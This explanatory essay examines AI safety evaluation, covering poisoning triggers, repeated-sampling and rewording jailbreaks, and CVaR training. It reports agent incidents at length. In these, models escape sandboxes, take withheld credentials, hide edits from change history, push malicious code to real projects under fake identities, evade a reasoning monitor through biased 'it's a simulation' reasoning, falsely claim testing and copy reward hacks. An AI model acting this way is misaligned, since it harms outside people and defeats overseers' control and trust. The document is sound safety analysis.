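The untrained model's rate under the inoculation prompt was 4.3%. So replacing four fifths of the bad examples with good ones more than doubled the misalignment in that context, while a test with the normal prompt would have shown almost no misalignment. The rates are the highest each run reached during training, averaged over three runs, so they are probably somewhat higher than a developer would get by stopping at a fixed point.

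A cleaner version of the experiment used lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists, with no German in them, for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. With these added, the student answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

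Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly attributes the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the name makes the difference. In their simplified regression model, the share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

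where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, L rises from about 3% with no clean examples to 76% with 100,000. That is close to the experiment, although they chose the constants for illustration and the formula doesn't explain every result. In the number experiment, unrelated instruction data in place of the clean lists had no such effect.

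Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves, used small models, and haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Nobody knows how often ordinary training data has this structure. But a developer who checks a set of examples by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### The limits of adversarial training

One remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for prompts that cause catastrophic behavior and developers train the model until those prompts no longer cause it. This puts rare failures in the training sample far more often than chance would. Dai and colleagues did a version of this in Safe RLHF, adding prompts from successful attacks in the second and third rounds.

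The Alignment Research Center argues that training on failures found by a red team can't give confidence that a model will never behave catastrophically. Users may stumble on dangerous prompts that the red team never considered, or search for them with more resources than the red team had. As failures get rarer, finding even one can take more attempts than the red team can make, which leaves nothing to train on.

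The Center also worries about a deceptive model, one that has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, but perhaps so rarely that a red team would never see it happen. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. This doesn't show whether current models have harmful aims.

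Adversarial training can still help by removing the failures that people are most likely to find. Those failures may cause most of the harm if attackers search in much the same way as the red team. But if the red team finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is free of failures the search was unlikely to find.

### Does good behavior carry over to unseen cases?

The best objection is that models don't learn each case separately. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a lesson about every shop. If training on ordinary prompts teaches a model to care about avoiding harm, that training could also remove failures that were never sampled.

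In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage when acting as agents in fictional scenarios. They concluded that the models' harmlessness training hadn't covered such situations, since nearly all of it consisted of chats without tools. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The assistant takes no actions in these conversations, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the agentic tests as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Adding tool definitions to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

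But the same study shows that a repair can be narrow. Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests. Misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios.

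Both results are compatible with the training data because many different rules can fit the same examples. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right side of the screen during training. It earned full reward by moving right, and it still moved right when the coin was somewhere else. Explanations and varied examples probably help because they exclude more of the wrong rules.

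Bad behavior doesn't always spread either. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned many ways to cheat for reward but showed almost no other misalignment. That limited spread is reassuring, but it is also a reason not to assume that a good habit learned in one setting will carry over to all others.

Evidence from models in use is mixed as well. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that biased reasoning has declined across its production models, perhaps because of better training environments. It also says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

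The objection seems right that good training usually improves more than the cases it covers, but how far the improvement reaches is much less clear. A fall from 22% to 3% on a set of difficult scenarios is a real gain, but it doesn't show whether one-in-a-million failures also became rarer.

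## Do chat models that refuse once keep refusing over thousands of tries?

Often they don't. Angell and colleagues repeatedly sent the same 313 harmful requests to five small open models. All five eventually gave harmful answers to many requests they had refused at first.

The requests come from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and contain no jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). Each model first gave one greedy answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token. It then gave 10,000 answers to each request, sampled from its own token probabilities (a temperature of 1.0). The judge was a small model trained for this benchmark, used with a cutoff of 0.75.

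| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests that got at least one harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about 232 of these out of 313, and each could have gotten a single harmful answer or thousands. A request has a 63% chance of being counted if its chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, and about a 10% chance if it is one in 100,000. So the column shows roughly how many requests have an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. It doesn't show that the model complies with 74% of harmful requests when someone asks once.

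The other 26% aren't necessarily safe either. If a request gets 10,000 harmless answers in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a harmful answer is below about three in 10,000. Few people would send a request that many times, but a script could, or 10,000 users could each send it once.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2-7B, an older model. It gave no harmful answers when they made each of 50 requests once. When they made each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, found one for all of them, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

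### Could the judge be wrong?

A request lands in the last column if the judge wrongly flags even one of its 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would land there, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The error rate can't have been that high for every model, since Olmo's figure is only 17.9%. If the judge made mistakes equally often on all five models, wrong flags could account for at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

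But judges probably don't make mistakes equally often on all models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) of the 6,642 answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful to be actually harmful. Most of these answers came from jailbreak attacks, which can produce strange text that causes judging errors, so the figure may not apply to plain requests. Still, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests were among the hardest for the other judges in the audit.

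The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. A single flag in 10,000 answers could easily be a mistake, but hundreds of flagged answers to the same request are good evidence of a tail.

### More tries can change which model looks safer

Angell and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but that this changes after 1,000 tries per request. The table doesn't quite show Llama starting out better, because the two models are tied on greedy answers. But in a separate test with 100 tries on each of 100 requests, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11 requests and Qwen to 17. After 10,000 tries on the full set, Llama is ten percentage points worse. The six-request difference could be luck, so the evidence that Llama ends up worse is stronger than the evidence that it starts out better.

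Two invented models, each tested on 100 requests, show how such a reversal can happen.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a 5% chance of a harmful answer | 17 | 10 |
| Requests with a 1-in-3,000 chance | 0 | 65 |
| Requests with no chance | 83 | 25 |
| Average share of harmful answers | 0.85% | 0.52% |
| Requests with a harmful answer in 100 tries (expected) | 17 | 12 |
| Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 tries (expected) | 17 | 73 |

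Model D is better on average and is the better choice if people mostly ask once. But someone willing to try 10,000 times can get D to give harmful answers to about four times as many requests.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that models with similar scores on a shallow test of three answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when sampled repeatedly. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, though, so a higher failure rate doesn't always mean more harm.

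### Rewording a request can matter more than repeating it

Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword each request in 25 ways, without asking it to get around safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the probability that the model being tested would give a harmful answer to each version, by sampling from a less safe copy of that model.

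Rewording a request often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. For another, Phi-4's rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The five-in-a-trillion figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling.

They could check the larger effects by drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests, both in the original wording and in the rewording with the highest estimate.

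| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. The figures are for the worst of 25 rewordings, so a user who rewords a request once would usually see a smaller effect. Some of the published rewordings are also milder than the originals. One leaves out the user's admission that they want to trick a shop, so part of the difference may come from a change in meaning.

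One defense against repeated tries is to have the model always give its most likely answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, five times at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed between runs for 23.6% of requests. At zero, where it should always give its most likely answer, that fell to 5.1%. This defense only helps against people who repeat the same words, since a new wording can have a different most likely answer.

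How much these changes matter depends on the request. In Larsen's more detailed study of Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label. Reproducing a copyrighted passage is usually less harmful than encouraging self-harm, so the number of unstable requests may overstate the danger.

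### Averages can hide weak spots in language and tense

The same request can also be much riskier in one language or tense than in another. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which are far more capable than the models above. It used 60 harmful prompts about West African situations, written in English and in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. Each prompt had four versions, set in the past, present, future or a mixture of times.

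Across the three models, 57.2% of answers were safe when the prompt was about the future, but only 15.6% when it was about the past. Here are the shares of safe answers for GPT-5.1, whose average was 38.1%:

| Time of the prompt | In English | In Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Present | 61.7% | 30.0% |
| Future | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Mixed | 40.0% | 21.7% |

The effect of language depended on the tense. Switching from English to Hausa lowered GPT-5.1's safety rate by 31.7 percentage points in the present tense but by only 1.7 points in the past tense, where most answers were already unsafe. Claude and Gemini were somewhat safer in Hausa than in English. Gemini had the lowest safety rate, 8.3% (five safe answers out of 60), in English in the past tense.

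Asking how people committed a crime years ago may also have more innocent uses than asking for help with one now, so some of these answers may be less harmful than the label suggests. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 answers, and most of its mistakes were harmful answers it missed. On a smaller sample of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, it rated 26% safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe.

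### Did the tail grow as the average improved?

The results so far show that a good average can hide rare failures or a weak spot, but not that either got worse as the average improved. Angell and colleagues compared different models, not older and newer versions of one model, and Said and Sani tested no predecessors of their three models.

In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of Qwen-VL models, which can read images as well as text. They gave each model harmful requests in ten languages and took one greedy answer to each request. The harmful part was in the text of some requests and in the image of others. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

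| Requests | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.8% | 46.5% | 31.3% |
| Harmful text, English and Chinese | 67.8% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| Harmful text, eight other languages | 70.3% | 56.6% | 35.7% |
| Harmful image, English and Chinese | 43.6% | 37.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmful image, eight other languages | 35.9% | 37.4% | 29.8% |

The study classes English and Chinese as high-resource languages. For harmful text, the gap between these two and the other languages grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Harmful answers in the other languages still fell by about half, but English and Chinese improved even faster.

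Only the last row got worse at any point, rising about 1.5 points between the first two generations. When Shi and colleagues graded the answers with a second judge, that row improved instead, from 40.6% to 39.0%. They suspect that models sometimes give safe answers in these languages only because they misread the image. If so, reading images better could expose more harmful behavior, but the rate was lower in the third generation than in the first.

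*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) is the closest match to the pattern. Mitra ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma models and measured what share of the attacks kept by the search produced harmful answers. The overall share fell from 21.3% for Gemma 1 to 12.3% for Gemma 4, but the share for misinformation rose from 7.4% to 52.8%, after reaching 79.6% for Gemma 3.

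This is an example of one category looking worse while the average looks better, but the evidence is weak. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and claims no statistical significance. The misinformation rate for Gemma 4 had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, and a larger judge model used in an audit confirmed only six of nine misinformation answers as harmful. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters. The most dangerous categories improved. The rate for chemical and biological weapons fell from 13.0% to zero, and the rate for cybercrime fell from 70.4% to 1.9%.

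Larsen's data also include two successive models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The share of answers that were refusals rose from 81.3% to 92.5%, but the share of requests with inconsistent decisions barely changed, from 26.3% to 27.7%. This is only weak evidence that average behavior improved while rare failures did not. A request that the old model always answered, and the new one answers once in 20 tries, would count as newly inconsistent even though the new model handles it much more safely. The judge also gave different labels to some identical answers, and 20 tries per request are too few to reveal much about rare failures.

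*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less often than older ones, while a newer Qwen model refused more. These refusal rates don't answer the question either, because a model that refuses less could be more harmful or just better at giving a safe answer.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found no sign of growing harm in Llama models. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12% on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. But Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 74% of Angell and colleagues' requests after 10,000 tries. The prompts were different, but a model with a near-zero rate of unsafe answers on one test can still give harmful answers to many requests on another when each is repeated enough times.

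A better test would give an old and a new model of similar size the same requests thousands of times and have people check the flagged answers. None of these studies did that. The best hint comes from Angell and colleagues' first table, where, apart from the tie, models with fewer harmful greedy answers also gave harmful answers to fewer requests after 10,000 tries. This suggests that the average and the tail usually improve together. But the table covers only five models, of different sizes and from several developers, so it can't show whether that holds from one version to the next.

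## Have AI agents become safer on average but more harmful when they fail?

Anthropic made a similar claim about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the system card, the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that it most reliably acted as its developers intended. But Anthropic added that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes both statements.

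Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide might put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide can take them on harder climbs.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives more specific reasons. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, so it was better at getting around restrictions. People also let it work more autonomously. Anthropic's own staff used it for research, model training and security, sometimes without checking on it often. The company estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and to succeed, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous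 models". Failures had become less frequent, but each could do more damage, and the model had more chances to fail.

Anthropic's estimate covers only the risk that the model would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in ways that make later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so a higher risk of tampering doesn't have to mean more total harm.

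### Anthropic's own measurements

*Overview*, an unofficial wiki about the system card, puts Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. If those figures are right, destructive actions became about 31 times rarer. Total harm from them would still have risen if use multiplied by average damage per action grew more than 31-fold, and we can't tell from the rates alone whether it did.

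The system card also describes some severe failures, which another forum post, *claude mythos preview system card*, reproduces at length. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and message a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched a computer's memory for credentials, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

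In less than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files without permission and kept its edits out of the change history.

Anthropic reports that even these early versions took unwanted actions less often than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the remaining failures were still alarming, but Anthropic often gave the new model more access and less supervision than it had given earlier models. An older model with the same freedom might have done similar things, if it was capable of them.

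All the severe incidents came before some of Anthropic's most effective safety training. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and found none by the final version. Average and worst-case behavior may therefore have improved together during development. Finding no cover-ups is more reassuring if people had used the final version heavily, since a failure rarer than one in a million would probably take several million transcripts to show up.

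Average behavior didn't keep improving with every release. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions much less often than Opus 4.7, and that its alignment results were similar to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the behavior of Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, but better than that of all other earlier Claude models. Some of Mythos 5's responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than before, but it set a record on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

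Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognized these actions as violations while taking them. The system card's examples of shortcomings are milder. Mythos 5 claimed to have tested work end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

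### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of a severe failure came a few weeks later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

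In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them. A score based on actual damage would therefore count this incident as almost harmless, despite the harm it could have caused.

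The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because this configuration of the model wasn't available outside the tests and the task was unusually hard. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That error doesn't fully explain the rule-breaking, because the model sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed.

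The nine runs weren't independent either, because one failure made others more likely. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### What happened when researchers replayed it

In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue the task or asked it questions about the maintainer.

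Once the prompt had about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

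A safety test that questioned Mythos 5 without observing its actions would have missed most of this danger. Five other models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

In the replays, Mythos 5 continued the attack more consistently than any other model, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had rated its overall behavior as better than theirs. This nearly fits the pattern of better average behavior with worse rare failures, but the comparison is biased against Mythos 5. The researchers chose this situation because Mythos 5 had failed in it, and the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had started. Replaying one of Opus 4.7's failures might have made Mythos 5 look better.

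### Recklessness and biased reasoning

Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

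Anthropic identified two problems. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers reran parts of the incident, it stopped only after they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

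Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis of the AISI incident. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they saw favored the conclusion that would let the model continue.

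Biased reasoning can also cause failures to go uncounted. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the PyPI attack because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Other safeguards, including new monitors that can block actions as they happen, would have caught the attack. But a failure rate based only on the first monitor could leave out some of the most serious cases.

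### Do newer models attack less?

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether the behavior was more general. Each challenge started with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
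| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had rated their overall alignment as about the same. Differences in ability or run length may explain part of this gap. Opus 4.8 hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. When it didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by their average alignment results would have had no warning of this difference.

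The rate rose across the three OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% could reflect inability more than restraint. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently with a real target.

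Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could behave worse in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't conclude that the newer models are better aligned.

Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident also showed an improvement, but a smaller one. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's challenges, those two newer models had rates of 1% or less. Both simulations suggest that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, but a rate from either one is weak evidence of how often they would attack in a different situation.

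In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This offers little reassurance, because Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. They recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model writes that the environment is simulated.

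### Why incident counts aren't failure rates

AISI reported the failures it observed and the total number of runs. Lists of published incidents usually leave out the total. Järviniemi and colleagues cite nine reports of misalignment that OpenAI had published by September 2026, along with notices about three incidents. These counts don't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because they also depend on how many tasks the agents did, how thoroughly the company searched, and which cases it chose to publish.

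Anthropic's count, for example, rose because of a second search. In July it reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in some transcripts that the first search had missed, in which the model had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. But almost none of those transcripts came from a hard hacking task with accidental internet access. In Anthropic's simulation of that situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. To predict future incidents, it is more useful to know how often agents will face such situations, which depends on the people who deploy them as well as on the models.

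Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents also had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. A count of such incidents partly measures how carefully organizations run their tests.

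### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most safety scores also come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what happens when agents can see one another's work. It includes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About four fifths of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. Cheating meant writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which any code that passed the tests was labeled as accepted.

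| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

Going by these figures, a single-agent average can be very misleading for a group. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating. If they work independently, about one of them will cheat on average. Now suppose they do a second round after reading the record of the first. There is a 69% chance that the record contains at least one cheat, in which case about 15 agents will cheat in the second round. If it contains none, probably no agents will cheat. The average for the second round is therefore between 10 and 11 agents.

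In this kind of clustering, the first failure causes the others, unlike when a hundred copies fail because of the same bad update. The agents in AISI's test that reused another agent's accounts are a real example with higher stakes.

Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Catching a failure may therefore not prevent similar failures if other agents can still read it.

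Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and none of the work had labels. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Agents that could see at least one neighbor's cheat went on to cheat 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

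But the cheating didn't always spread. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a programming test does little harm by itself. The experiments are good evidence that a low failure rate for single agents can become a high one in a group, but they don't show that catastrophic actions spread as easily.

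### Which explanation fits best?

The worse incidents of 2026 have at least four possible explanations. Newer agents could be more inclined to do harm or more capable of it. People could also be using them more, or watching them more closely.

Closer scrutiny explains some of the rise in reported incidents, since Anthropic's fourth case had gone unnoticed for months. Wider use probably explains some too. But neither can explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than other models in the same 100 simulated challenges.

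Greater capability could explain the rising rates of the OpenAI models. It could also explain the results for Opus 4.8, whose stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles. If a model is willing to attack but can't create the account it needs, a more capable successor with the same inclinations will do more harm. But capability can't be the only cause. In its reasoning, Opus 5 usually rejected attacks as harmful or out of scope, and Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be an outlier on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been more inclined to attack in these situations than the models around it, even though its average results were good.

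There is fairly good evidence that agents became safer on average from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although that evidence comes from the company that makes them. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the average got slightly worse. There is also good evidence that newer agents can attempt more harmful things, such as a long campaign against a real software project.

It is much less certain that AI agents' failures now do more harm on average. The published incidents are a selection of the worst ones, and nobody knows how much damage the many smaller failures of old and new agents have done. The known damage has also been small so far. In the AISI incident, that was partly because a maintainer carefully reviewed a piece of code and rejected it.

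## Does training on the worst share of outcomes (CVaR) help?

Training on CVaR can help with bad outcomes that are fairly common, but it does very little about one-in-a-million disasters. CVaR averages only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share, so training on it gives failures more weight than training on expected value does.

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself.

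| Policy | Reward in 95% of cases | Reward in the other 5% | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | −1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

A scores 0.02 higher than B on the expected-value training objective, while B scores 1.5 higher on the CVaR objective. If −1 stands for a serious accident, B is probably the better choice.

But maximizing CVaR alone can sacrifice too much average performance. A policy that always earns 0.51 would beat B, although its mean is much lower, because CVaR at 5% doesn't depend on how good the other 95% of cases are. One compromise is to maximize the mean while keeping CVaR above a limit, and *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) presents two algorithms for this. A limit of zero rules out A, and B wins because it has the highest mean of the remaining policies.

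### A formula without sorting

To compute CVaR directly, we first have to find the quantile where the worst share begins, and this quantile moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids the problem. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it for rewards, where higher is better:

CVaR(Z) = max over η of { η − E[(η − Z)₊] / α }

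Here Z is the reward, α is the share of outcomes counted as worst (0.05 for the worst 5%), and η is a trial threshold. The term (η − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the reward falls below the threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

On the office's ten tasks from earlier, the agent saved 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, −2 and −16 hours. The worst 20%, the last two tasks, averaged −9 hours.

| Threshold η | Average shortfall | η − shortfall / 0.2 |
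|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | −14 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −9 |
| −2 | 1.4 | −9 |
| −10 | 0.6 | −13 |

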